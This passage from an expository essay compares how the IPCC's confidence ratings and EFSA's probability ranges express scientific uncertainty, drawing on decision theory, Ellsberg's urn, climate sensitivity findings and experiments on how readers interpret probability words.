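Using 50% for ignorance also leads to claims that nobody intended. A team with no idea how far a melting ice sheet will raise the sea might give a 50% chance that the rise will exceed 1 metre, and also a 50% chance that it will exceed 2 metres. Together these answers imply that there is no chance of a rise between 1 and 2 metres, which the team has no grounds to rule out. Careful assessors would notice and change one of the figures, but that would mean making the judgment about ice sheets they had said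 they could not make. EFSA's "inconclusive" guards against the same mistake.

### What exactly the rating rates

Some people who want the strength of knowledge reported think the IPCC does it badly. Aven and Renn (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC*, reviewed the Fifth Assessment Report and its guidance note. They concluded that the IPCC lacks a convincing theoretical foundation for its treatment of uncertainty, defines risk too narrowly as a function of consequences and probability, and doesn't define its concepts precisely. Aven (2020), in *Climate change risk*, adds that the IPCC fails to integrate its probabilities with its judgments about the strength of the knowledge behind them. On this view, assessors should report both and explain how they fit together.

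The complaint is fair, because the confidence rating mixes several things. Keynes's weight is the same for a claim and its denial, since the same evidence bears on both. The IPCC rates confidence in the validity of a finding, so a claim refuted by many good studies would get very low confidence despite the great weight of evidence. The IPCC's grade for evidence is closer to what Keynes meant, but it also covers quality and consistency. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of attempts to formalise the scales, notes that Runde found at least two ideas of weight in Keynes, neither of which includes the quality or diversity of evidence.

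Keynes also thought that people can compare the weight of two arguments only in special cases, such as when both concern the same conclusion and one argument's evidence includes all of the other's. The IPCC has teams rate their confidence in findings about monsoons and sea levels on the same five-level scale, which assumes that people can compare weight in many more cases.

Agreement among experts is another separate consideration. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, propose a formal model of how the two scales fit together. They compare a group of coin experts who all put heads at 50% with a group in which half say 0% and half say 100%. The average is 50% in both groups, but it seems reasonable to have more confidence in the first. They therefore think the IPCC can reasonably combine evidence and agreement into one rating. However, "medium confidence" may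 then mean plenty of conflicting evidence or a little undisputed evidence, and readers can't tell which unless the report also gives the two grades separately. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay for new research or bring the existing experts together.

The meaning of the IPCC's likelihoods is not obvious either. EFSA's probabilities express what its assessors believe, but Dethier (2023) shows in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC's often don't. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019 compared with the late nineteenth century, the 2021 report drew on three studies, which gave 5–95% intervals of 0.89–1.17 °C, 0.92–1.30 °C and 0.94–1.22 °C. At least one interval was Bayesian, meaning that the true value has a 90% probability of lying inside it. At least one other was classical, meaning that if researchers used the method many times, 90% of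 the intervals it produced would contain the true value. The IPCC reported 0.8–1.3 °C, the smallest range to a tenth of a degree that covered all three, and called it "likely".

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood only scores how well a hypothesis fits the evidence under some method. If so, somebody has to judge how far to trust the method, and that is probably the best use for a separate rating. But in the example, the IPCC authors put part of that judgment into the probability, as EFSA would want. Each study gave a 90% interval, and the IPCC assigned a probability of only 66% or more to a range wider than any of those intervals.

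### What a rating adds to a single bet

Precise Bayesians, who think a person should have one exact probability for each claim, have a strong reply. Suppose the regulator has to take a bet now that pays $100 if a single toss lands heads. If the coin's true frequency of heads is p, the bet is worth p × $100 on average. She doesn't know p, so she averages over its possible values, and because the bet's value is proportional to p, only the average p affects the result. That average is 50% for both coins, so both bets are worth $50. The bet is also worth $50 if she trusts two experts equally and one says 20% while the other says 80%.

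A confidence rating therefore seems to have no effect on her decision. Bradley and colleagues show that putting numbers on her confidence doesn't change this. If she weights each candidate probability by her confidence in it and adds up the expected benefits, she will act exactly like someone who holds the single averaged probability, and she can never prefer to bet on the tested coin.

The argument is correct, but the average is enough only when the payoff depends on one toss. The chance of two heads in a row is 25.1% for the tested coin and 33.3% for the untested one, because the untested coin may be heavily biased, which makes a run of heads more likely. A precise Bayesian can accept this and still see no use for the words "low confidence". She would say that the regulator has asked a new question and should get a probability for that too.

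The rating becomes more useful when the regulator can learn something before she decides. Suppose she can bet $100 at even odds on heads or tails after watching one free toss. Before the toss, she gives both coins a 50% chance of heads, so she can't expect to gain from betting on either. If the toss lands heads, her probability of heads rises to 50.2% for the tested coin and 66.7% for the untested one. Betting on heads then gains her about 50 cents on average with the tested coin and about $33 with the untested one. The gains are the same if she sees a tail and bets on tails.

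Keynes saw part of this. He thought that when people know little but could know more, it is often best to find out more, though he could see no principle for deciding when to stop. The calculation supplies one, which is to stop when the next piece of evidence costs more than it is worth on average. To use it, a regulator needs an idea of how far her probability might move, and "low confidence" gives her only a rough one. The rating can also mislead her, because the IPCC's ratings describe the evidence that researchers have already collected. If a question has limited evidence and no prospect of more, she gains nothing by waiting.

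The single-bet argument also assumes that she adopts the panel's probability as her own and has nothing to add to it. Decision-makers usually hear from several groups. Suppose one group puts heads at 50% after its 198 tosses, and another says 70% after 8 tosses of the same coin, 6 of them heads. A regulator who knows only the two figures might average them and get 60%. If she also knows how many tosses each group made, she can combine them into 105 heads and 101 tails, which gives a probability of 51%. So even for a single bet made today, the amount of evidence behind each figure affects what she should believe. This reasoning is harder to apply where experts share most of their evidence and differ in how they read it.

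### Ellsberg's urn

The regulator might also dislike betting on odds that nobody knows. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one ball, and people choose between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
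|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, each time picking the bet whose odds they know (30 in 90 for A and 60 in 90 for D). No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is more probable than black, but since C and D both pay on yellow, preferring D to C implies the opposite. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, and Kandlikar and colleagues cite strong evidence that it is distinct from an ordinary dislike of risk.

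For people with this preference, a confidence rating matters even for a single bet made now. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the preference is rational.

Critics point out that bets C and D differ from A and B only in what they pay on yellow, and that this payment should not affect the choice because it is the same for both bets in each pair. Suppose a woman picks D and then learns that the ball is not yellow. D now pays only on black and C only on red. If she is still wary of the unknown number of black balls, she will want to swap D for C, and she could have predicted this before she chose. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa added that if she may bet on either black or yellow, she can remove the ambiguity herself by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. Her chance of winning is then exactly 30 in 90 whatever the mixture, the same as for red. The philosopher John Broome,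 whom Bradley and colleagues quote, advises climate policymakers to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded" and do their best with the probabilities.

Defenders reply that a precise probability for the black balls is a guess, and that a person need not bet much on a guess. Bradley and colleagues compare a coin that has landed heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses with one about which nobody knows anything, an example that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. They call giving the unknown coin a 50% chance of heads a leap of faith, and find it hard to see why anyone should have to make it. They add that policymakers may reasonably refuse to act on such a guess when a lot is at stake. Raiffa's trick also doesn't help most policymakers, because a regulator can't toss a coin to decide whether she wins if a chemical is harmful or if it is safe.

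The critics' argument about changing one's mind seems harder to answer, since it shows a person making a plan she knows she will want to abandon. Defenders can say she should stick to the plan, but then they have to explain why she should ignore her later preference rather than her earlier one.

Kandlikar and colleagues treat ambiguity aversion as a departure from rational choice, and suggest that assessors avoid provoking it by conveying deep uncertainty without explicit probability ranges where they can. This is risky advice for an assessment body. It seems that decision-makers should choose how cautious to be when evidence is thin, just as they choose how much risk is acceptable, and they can be cautious only if assessors have told them that the evidence is thin.

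## Whether the width of a range can replace a confidence rating

EFSA wants its panels to show that evidence is thin by widening the range. If this works, a panel that writes 40–95% tells the regulator what an IPCC team would tell her with "low confidence", and she doesn't need a second scale.

The width of a range can replace a confidence rating when one panel applies the same standard to all its ranges, but not when panels differ in how sure they want to be that a range is wide enough. Suppose two panels estimate what share of a country's milk powder batches contains melamine, and both start by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally probable. One panel tests 100 batches, finds melamine in 50, and reports the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true share, which is about 40–60%. The other panel tests only 10 batches and finds melamine in 5, but it also reports about 40–60%,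 because it uses the range that has a 50% chance of containing the true share. Its 95% range would have been 23–77%.

EFSA guards against this mistake when a range describes a quantity. Benford and colleagues tell assessors to specify whether the limits contain every possible value or contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. They don't require anything similar when the range describes a probability, so "likely (66–90%)" doesn't show how sure the panel is that 66% and 90% are the right limits.

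EFSA's table of terms adds a smaller distortion. "About as likely as not" covers 33 percentage points, while "almost impossible" covers one. A panel that uses these terms may therefore report a much wider range for one claim than for another, even if the evidence for both is equally good.

### The climate sensitivity findings

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report shows what can go wrong when confidence has its own scale. It contains three findings about climate sensitivity.

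| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5 and 4.5 °C | Likely | 66–100% | High |
| Below 1 °C | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | High |
| Above 6 °C | Very unlikely | 0–10% | Medium |

Most readers would conclude that scientists have strong evidence about low and middling values and weaker evidence about very high ones. In 2018 Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill, who had earlier worked together on *Climate Change Assessments*, showed that this reading leads to a contradiction. The argument needs only arithmetic:

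1. The IPCC has high confidence that there is at least a 66% chance, or about two thirds, that climate sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C.
2. The probabilities of all possible values add up to 100%, so all the values outside that interval share at most about a third.
3. Every value above 6 °C is outside the interval.
4. The chance of a value above 6 °C is therefore at most about a third, which the IPCC calls "unlikely" (0–33%).
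5. Anyone with high confidence in the starting point should have at least as much confidence in what follows from it.

So the IPCC is committed to a high-confidence statement about values above 6 °C, where its confidence seemed to be only medium. A chance of at most 10% that the value is above 6 °C is the same as a chance of at least 90% that it is 6 °C or below, so the IPCC has also made a medium-confidence statement about a region that includes 1.5 to 4.5 °C, where its confidence seemed to be high.

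The IPCC could avoid the clash by requiring authors to use one confidence level for each quantity. But they could then no longer report that they know less about extreme warming than about moderate warming, which policymakers presumably want to know. The IPCC could instead reject step 5 and hold that a finding's confidence does not carry over to its consequences. But then nobody could use an IPCC finding to infer anything the IPCC had not written down, and a regulator who worked out the 33% would not know how far to trust it.

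### Confidence in a probability

Helgeson and colleagues propose instead that confidence should apply to the probability statement rather than to the outcome. The IPCC would then have medium confidence that the probability of values above 6 °C is 0–10%, and high confidence that it is 0–33%. Both can be true because the evidence may strongly support the wider range but only moderately support the narrower one.

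The proposal departs from the IPCC's procedure, in which a team rates its confidence in a finding before it considers a likelihood, and so can give each outcome only one rating. Under the proposal, a team can raise its confidence without new research by widening the probability range, or narrow the range by accepting less confidence.

The proposal uses sets of probability distributions. A distribution spreads 100% of probability over the possible values of a quantity. A team that can't settle on one distribution can keep several, and the range for an event then runs from the lowest probability any of them gives it to the highest. Each confidence level has its own set, and the sets are nested, so the set for high confidence contains everything in the set for medium confidence and usually more.

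The table below shows a made-up case with three distributions. The team considers A and B the most plausible, and these form its medium-confidence set. Its high-confidence set also includes C, which the team considers less plausible but can't dismiss.

| | Below 1 °C | 1–1.5 °C | 1.5–4.5 °C | 4.5–6 °C | Above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 0% | 2% | 90% | 7% | 1% |
| Distribution B | 2% | 5% | 75% | 10% | 8% |
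| Distribution C | 3% | 3% | 66% | 8% | 20% |
| **Medium confidence (A, B)** | 0–2% | 2–5% | 75–90% | 7–10% | 1–8% |
| **High confidence (A, B, C)** | 0–3% | 2–5% | 66–90% | 7–10% | 1–20% |

All three IPCC findings fit this table. The IPCC has high confidence that a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C is likely and that a value below 1 °C is extremely unlikely, and medium confidence that a value above 6 °C is very unlikely. The contradiction disappears because the rating no longer describes a region of the temperature scale.

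The sets can also be used to check whether findings about the same quantity are consistent. The findings are consistent if, and only if, some family of nested sets could produce all of them. Suppose a report gave the same event a probability of 0–10% with high confidence and 0–33% with medium confidence. These findings would be inconsistent, because every distribution in the medium-confidence set is also in the high-confidence set, so none can give the event a probability above 10%. Helgeson and colleagues expect that authors would seldom need more than two sets for this check.

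Published findings don't determine the sets. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley and colleagues, gives an example in which the probability of more than 6 °C is at most 20% with high confidence, as in the table above. The IPCC's findings imply only a limit of 33%. Anyone who wants a tighter limit has to ask the authors or invent the missing distributions.

The nested sets also restore some of the arithmetic that the IPCC gave up when it removed the numbers from its confidence scale. If one team has high confidence that a dry season is likely, and another has high confidence that a cold season is likely, then every distribution in the high-confidence set gives each event a probability of at least 66%. Each distribution must therefore give a season that is both dry and cold a probability of at least 66% + 66% − 100% = 32%, and the teams can report this lower bound with high confidence.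 With three such events, the lower bound on the probability that all three occur drops to zero.

The probability falls as findings accumulate, but the confidence stays high, even for a chain of ten findings. Bradley and colleagues admit that some people may find such results implausible. The results would be wrong if "high confidence" meant an 80% chance of being right, but the IPCC has insisted since 2010 that it doesn't. The harder requirement is that both teams mean the same thing by "high". Confidence has no shared scale like the 0 to 1 scale for probability, and Bradley and colleagues call developing one a major challenge.

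*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticises the proposal, arguing that the Panel cannot implement the model coherently and that the results could be unclear or misleading. A minister who reads "0–10%, medium confidence" and "0–33%, high confidence" may well conclude that the experts favour 33%, since that number is next to the word "high". Such pairs therefore need careful wording and an explanation, but this risk doesn't justify the old reading of the climate sensitivity findings, which is inconsistent however the IPCC words them.

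### What an EFSA range leaves out

For Helgeson and colleagues, a wider range brings more confidence, while for EFSA it is a sign of less. Both are right, because Helgeson and colleagues hold the evidence constant and EFSA holds the confidence level constant. The panel that tested 10 batches can be 50% sure of 40–60% and 95% sure of 23–77%, so it becomes more confident by widening its range. If both panels want to be 95% sure, the one with 10 batches has to write 23–77% and the one with 100 can write 40–60%, so weaker evidence requires a wider range. IPCC authors seem to think in EFSA's way. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) found that they gave wider probability intervals for "medium confidence" than for "high confidence".

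Width can therefore replace a confidence rating only if every panel requires the same degree of support for its ranges and readers know what that degree is. EFSA does not specify a degree, so an EFSA range is like one of the bottom two rows of the table without its label. "1–20%" might be a range the panel would defend against almost any critic, or its best guess with a small margin on either side.

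So a regulator can't tell how much the range would narrow if she accepted less support, as she might for a decision that is cheap and easy to reverse. In the made-up case, it would narrow from 1–20% to 1–8%, but she wouldn't know this if the panel published only the wider range.

A regulator also can't tell from the range why it is wide. The panel may have had few studies, or good studies that conflict, or one shaky assumption on which everything else depends. EFSA's list of unquantified uncertainties covers only those the panel left out of the range, but Benford and colleagues also require the report to document every source of uncertainty the panel identified and how it evaluated each one. They add that decision-makers may want to know which sources contribute most, to decide what further work to pay for. A regulator who reads this documentation will learn more about the causes than she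 would from a confidence rating of "medium".

EFSA's conditional conclusions can even recover part of the trade-off between precision and support. In the earlier example, the panel could report both the 90% that rested on an assumption about unpublished studies and the 72–92% that allowed for doubts about it. Readers would then have a precise figure with less support and a range with more. They would also know which assumption accounts for the difference, which an IPCC rating doesn't show. But this works only when the panel can trace its doubt to a particular assumption, and general unease about a young field is hard to express as a condition.

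Precise Bayesians and defenders of imprecise probability disagree about what a range is. To a precise Bayesian, "66–90%" is an unfinished answer, good enough if every figure inside it would lead to the same decision. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book on imprecise probability Benford and colleagues cite, treats it as complete. Consider a contract that pays €100 if a claim turns out to be true. A precise Bayesian has a single price for it, say €75, and will buy below that price and sell above it. Walley's assessor will buy at up to €66, sell at €90 or more, and do neither in between. EFSA uses both ideas. Its definition of an approximate probability assumes that the panel would reach a precise figure given more time, which suits the precise Bayesian, but its advice to widen the range when evidence is weak is closer to Walley. Benford and colleagues point out that the calculations are the same either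 way. But a regulator might want to know whether a range would narrow if she gave the panel another month, or only if she paid for new studies.

### How wide is wide enough

A panel that refused to take any risk of being wrong could nearly always justify a range of 0–100%. Bradley and colleagues similarly argue that a team required to report climate sensitivity with very high confidence on the IPCC's scale might have to include so many distributions that its ranges would be almost uninformative. Any range useful to a regulator therefore leaves out some possibilities that the evidence does not completely rule out.

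Deciding how many to leave out is partly a judgment about how cautious to be. Bradley and colleagues think that judgment belongs to the people affected and their representatives. EFSA should agree, since its own rules let decision-makers determine how much certainty is enough. Yet a panel that settles on 66–90% instead of 50–95% has answered part of that question itself, and nobody outside the panel can see how.

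Bradley and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors report the same event at two confidence levels where the evidence allows. They had found no IPCC finding reported this way. They also suggest that policymakers say early which confidence levels they need, and they note that the IPCC's guidance gives no advice on choosing between a narrow range with medium confidence and a wide one with high confidence. An EFSA panel could do much the same by giving two ranges, one it considers well supported and one merely plausible. This would add a line to an opinion, and it seems the easiest way to make up for the missing confidence rating.

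### The regress objection

If a probability needs a confidence rating, the rating may need one too, because a team can be unsure whether its confidence is medium or low. In EFSA's melamine exercise, the six assessors agreed on the evidence but split four to two over the rating. A third scale for confidence in the rating would raise the same problem, as would any scale added after it.

EFSA has a version of this problem too, because assessors who judge the effect of an uncertainty can also be unsure of that judgment. Benford and colleagues recommend that they choose a range, adjust it if needed to reflect how hard it was to choose, and then stop. A panel might start with 60–80% and widen it to 50–85% because its reasoning was rough. This has the advantage of keeping everything on one scale, but it doesn't show how sure the panel is of the 50% and 85% limits.

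Defenders of the IPCC's approach usually reply that a confidence rating requires much less of a team than a probability does. Bradley and colleagues ask why people who struggle to give a precise probability should find it easier to put precise weights on their confidence, and conclude that the IPCC is right to ask only for a ranking. A team has to judge that it is more confident in "0–33%" than in "0–10%", but not by how much.

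Ranking confidence levels instead of numbering them also keeps the confidence scale separate from the probability scale. A precise Bayesian can use numerical confidence weights to average several probabilities into one, as in the single bet on a coin, but nobody can do this with "medium" and "high".

So the regress is no reason to prefer either format. Both stop after one step, EFSA by widening the range and the IPCC by adding a confidence rating, and both leave some doubt about the last judgment. People stop somewhere in every kind of measurement, usually when another step would no longer change what anyone does. For most decisions, doubt about whether a rating is medium or low matters less than the rating itself, and further levels of doubt hardly matter.

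### Reporting likelihood alone

In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues recommended that IPCC authors working on the Sixth Assessment Report should preferably report only a likelihood where they can give one. They had found that the Fifth Assessment's teams dealt with the overlap between the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how. Some had adjusted the likelihood to reflect their confidence, for example by choosing a wider range when they trusted the evidence less. If a team does this and also reports "medium confidence", a careful reader may discount the finding twice for the same weakness.

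Helgeson and colleagues object that a government that can afford only one of two policies might reasonably choose the one with the better-supported case, and it can't tell which that is from likelihoods alone. But they accept that authors could move confidence ratings from a report's main text to the part that documents the evidence for each finding, if this made the report easier to read.

The recommendation gives up less than it appears to, because under the IPCC's rules a likelihood stated without a confidence rating already implies at least high confidence. An EFSA range does not include that information. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report kept the 2010 framework and illustrated it with a diagram reproduced from Mach and colleagues.

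If a report uses a single fixed confidence level, its authors have to widen every range until it reaches that level, and some useful findings are lost. Judging by its published findings, if the Fifth Assessment had reported only what it could support with high confidence, it could have said only that a climate sensitivity above 6 °C was "unlikely", meaning a chance of up to a third. There were also fairly good grounds for thinking that the chance was below a tenth, and a government deciding how much to spend on protection against extreme warming would want to know both figures.

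## What authors and readers do with each format

Two figures for extreme warming would help that government only if the IPCC's authors agreed on what "medium confidence" means and the government's officials understood it too. Surveys, interviews and word counts suggest that the authors often don't agree. Readers also misread the likelihood words, but printing numbers next to the words corrects much of that. Experimenters have had far less success getting readers to understand confidence ratings.

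### How IPCC authors use the two scales

The IPCC uses its confidence scale, which has no numbers, more often than its likelihood scale, which does. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in Working Group I's volume of the Fifth Assessment Report, even though that volume covers the physics of the climate, where one would expect probabilities to be easiest to give. Likelihood terms seldom appear in the volume on the impacts of climate change, according to Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014), a commentary published the day that volume was released. Janzwood found that the earlier rise in confidence terms had carried over into three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice.

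Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also found that the terms cluster in the middle of both scales. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "low" or "medium" and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms never made up more than 8% in any part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this remarkably conservative for a field with an overwhelming consensus that people are warming the planet. But a count can't show that IPCC authors understated what they knew, because they mostly attach these terms to questions that are still open. For example, the volume's headline statement that the rise in carbon dioxide since 1750 is the largest contributor to the extra energy the planet is taking up has no term attached.

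Some of the IPCC authors Janzwood interviewed treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. If chapter teams differ in the same way, the "medium confidence" in "likely, medium confidence" would repeat the likelihood in one chapter and describe the quality of the estimate in another.

In 2018 Kause and colleagues surveyed experts contributing to the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. Of the 346 who opened the survey, many skipped questions. Among the 16 physical scientists who answered the question, 87% were familiar with the 2010 guidance, and 81% said they followed it always or very often. The figures were 64% and 53% for social scientists, and 64% and 50% for engineers. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" EFSA's format would not help with this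 question either, because it is not well defined.

The experts also turned grades for evidence and agreement into confidence ratings, and could decline to give one. The 2010 guidance provides for giving no rating when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% of the experts declined in that case, while 218 gave a rating.

Kause and colleagues then asked the experts what range of probabilities they would attach to each of four phrases, and checked whether each range fell within the IPCC's limits for that phrase.

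| Phrase | IPCC range | Experts' ranges that fell inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The check is strict, since an expert who wrote 60–90% for "likely" would fail it, but these experts help to write the reports. Each expert saw the four phrases twice, once alone and once in sentences from IPCC reports. Of the 111 experts who named a single discipline, 29% got none of the eight answers right, compared with 8% of the 39 who named several.

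The ranges for "medium confidence" were only about three percentage points wider on average, but both ends also moved towards 50%. In a made-up example, an expert who puts "likely, high confidence" at 70–90% might put "likely, medium confidence" at 63–86%. The experts seem to have read the confidence rating partly as a lower probability, contrary to the IPCC's guidance. This is evidence against using two scales, and it fits the overlap that Mach and colleagues found in the Fifth Assessment. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experts were interpreting phrases, not writing their own findings.

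Miersch and colleagues see a related problem in climate policy research, where authors often base confidence ratings on expert judgment that nobody else can retrace. They propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews of quantitative studies of past policies, with intermediate steps where no such review exists. This should make chapter teams more consistent, but it would not help readers who don't know what "medium confidence" means. It also works only for policies that governments have already tried.

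### Probability words with and without numbers

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how people read the IPCC's likelihood words, and published them in 2009, 2012 and 2014. Hart, Maxim and colleagues reviewed these and other studies for EFSA in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019). The numbers people gave for each word varied widely and overlapped with those for other words, and some people put the words in the wrong order. People also read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

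Giving people the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly. Printing the range beside the word each time, as in "very likely (90–100%)", helped more. The 2014 study confirmed this in 24 countries and 17 languages. EFSA's rules already require printing the range with the word, and the IPCC could do the same without changing either of its scales.

Similar experiments have used the word table in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analytic reports. "Very likely" means 80–95% in this table, according to *Individuals vs. BARD*, so the phrase has a third official meaning besides the IPCC's and EFSA's. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements containing the agencies' words. Some saw the percentages in brackets, some could click to open the table, some could hover over the word, and some got no help.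 Only the brackets made much difference. With them, 66% of interpretations matched the standard on average, compared with 32% for people who got no help.

Whether words add anything to the numbers is less clear. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. Numbers, with or without words, did better than words alone and made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of data from Wintle and colleagues, suggests that agencies could drop the words and report only ranges. Analysts could then set the limits of each range themselves instead of choosing a range from a fixed table.

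Another option is to base the word lists on how people already use the words, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Their list for climate science divided the probability scale into four ranges that don't overlap, each with its own phrase. People understood their lists better than the official ones, which supports EFSA's decision to remove the overlaps from the IPCC's table.

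Even a well-chosen word can mislead, because it conveys more than a probability. In research that Hart and colleagues review, people used "unlikely" and "improbable" mostly for things that don't happen at all, not for things that happen rarely. Another experiment compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word appeared alone or first, people tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. EFSA now tells its assessors to put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)".

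The severity of an outcome also affects how people read a probability word. Some studies in the review by Hart and colleagues found that people attach a lower probability to the same word when it describes a severe event, and another found that they attach a higher one. An assessment body that describes a disaster only as "unlikely" therefore can't predict whether its readers will overestimate or underestimate the probability.

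Authors can also exploit the vagueness of words. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) studied members of the public reporting probabilities to other people, and academic researchers reporting findings from papers to policymakers. When the senders stood to gain from persuading readers, they were 25–29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and this swayed readers. This evidence applies to the IPCC's confidence ratings and to unnumbered likelihood words, although review by outside experts and governments gives IPCC authors less freedom than the senders had.

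Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. This gives EFSA a good reason to prefer numbers, because it wants to leave the recommendation to the decision-maker.

### Problems with numbers and ranges

EFSA usually reports a range, and readers don't always interpret a range as intended. Hart and colleagues describe one study in which 22% of people focused on the highest value in a range of risks and another in which 20% picked one of the extremes. When nothing shows which values are more probable, many people treat them all as equally likely, while others favour the middle. People also tend to interpret a range to suit their political views, though a graph of the distribution reduces this. EFSA's "66–90%" comes without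 such a graph, so it is open to the same misreadings.

One-sided ranges can also mislead readers. Most people who read that the chance of something is "over 30%" guess a figure not far above 30%, although it could be anything up to 100%. If they read "more likely than not" (over 50%), a term both EFSA and the IPCC allow, in the same way, they would guess a figure only slightly above 50%. Hart and colleagues found no study of whether writing out both ends, as in "50–100%", would help.

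EFSA's target audiences seem to prefer a single figure to a range. In 2016 the authority commissioned five focus groups with 39 people, including officials, industry representatives, campaigners and members of the public. In all, 17 people preferred a single figure, such as "about an 80% chance", and four preferred a range. Most of the industry group preferred words. EFSA then ran an online survey in six languages that drew more than 1,900 responses. In it, 96% of respondents thought it at least helpful to communicate uncertainty, but the survey didn't directly compare the single figure with the range. Preferences are also weak evidence about understanding, and some focus group members chose the format they thought would suit the general public.

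The wording around a number matters too. EFSA's focus groups read the same result as about an 80% chance that exposure was within the safe level and as about a 20% chance that it exceeded that level. The first version left people's view of the risk mostly unchanged, while the second led some to see the risk as higher and others to see it as lower. The sample was small, but other research has found similar framing effects, and switching from words to numbers doesn't remove them.

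Numerical probabilities may cause more problems for the people who estimate them than for the people who read them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities became less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for information, contrary to the common worry that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But those who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were among the least accurate. This is a drawback of EFSA's approach, though training can reduce the overconfidence, and nobody would notice it if the same people wrote only in words.

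Several numbers for the same claim can confuse even an attentive reader. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) discusses the debate in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama said that he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. But the numbers also let him ask why one official said 95% and another 60%. The second explained that the mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. If both officials had said "likely", the president might not have known to ask.

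### Confidence ratings in US intelligence

US intelligence analysts must report likelihood and confidence separately, which IPCC authors can also do. Their agencies define confidence by factors such as the quantity and quality of information, gaps in knowledge and the risk of deception. In 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant a probability of 90%, or a probability of 60% on which most analysts agreed. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended.

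Experiments suggest that such confusion is common. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Both the analysts and the others consistently mixed up probability and confidence. The confidence words should mainly have changed the width of the range people gave around an estimate, but they had a larger effect on the estimate itself. The IPCC authors in the survey by Kause and colleagues also shifted their ranges towards the middle of the scale.

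This is probably the strongest evidence against two scales, though some of the shift may be reasonable. Someone who hears "90%, low confidence" from a source she doubts might sensibly choose a figure closer to her earlier belief. But she can't tell from the confidence word whether the analysts have already lowered their figure for the same reason.

Probability words alone also caused problems. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for a best estimate and for lower and upper limits at slightly different points in the experiment. For "likely" and "unlikely", about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave inconsistent figures for the same word. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative, although the analysts were about evenly split on which format they preferred.

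People do much better when a report explains the basis for a confidence rating. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much the assessment might change with more information. They presented 223 military officers and officials at the US National War College with three invented decisions about a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot. Each description gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound, followed by one short statement on each of the three parts. The researchers randomly varied the probability and the statements.

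The probability, the amount of disagreement and the scope for change each had a clear effect on the officials' support for acting, while the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The officials also used the statements sensibly when deciding whether to wait. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first.

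| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial disagreement among analysts | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Little disagreement among analysts | 5.19 | 4.31 |

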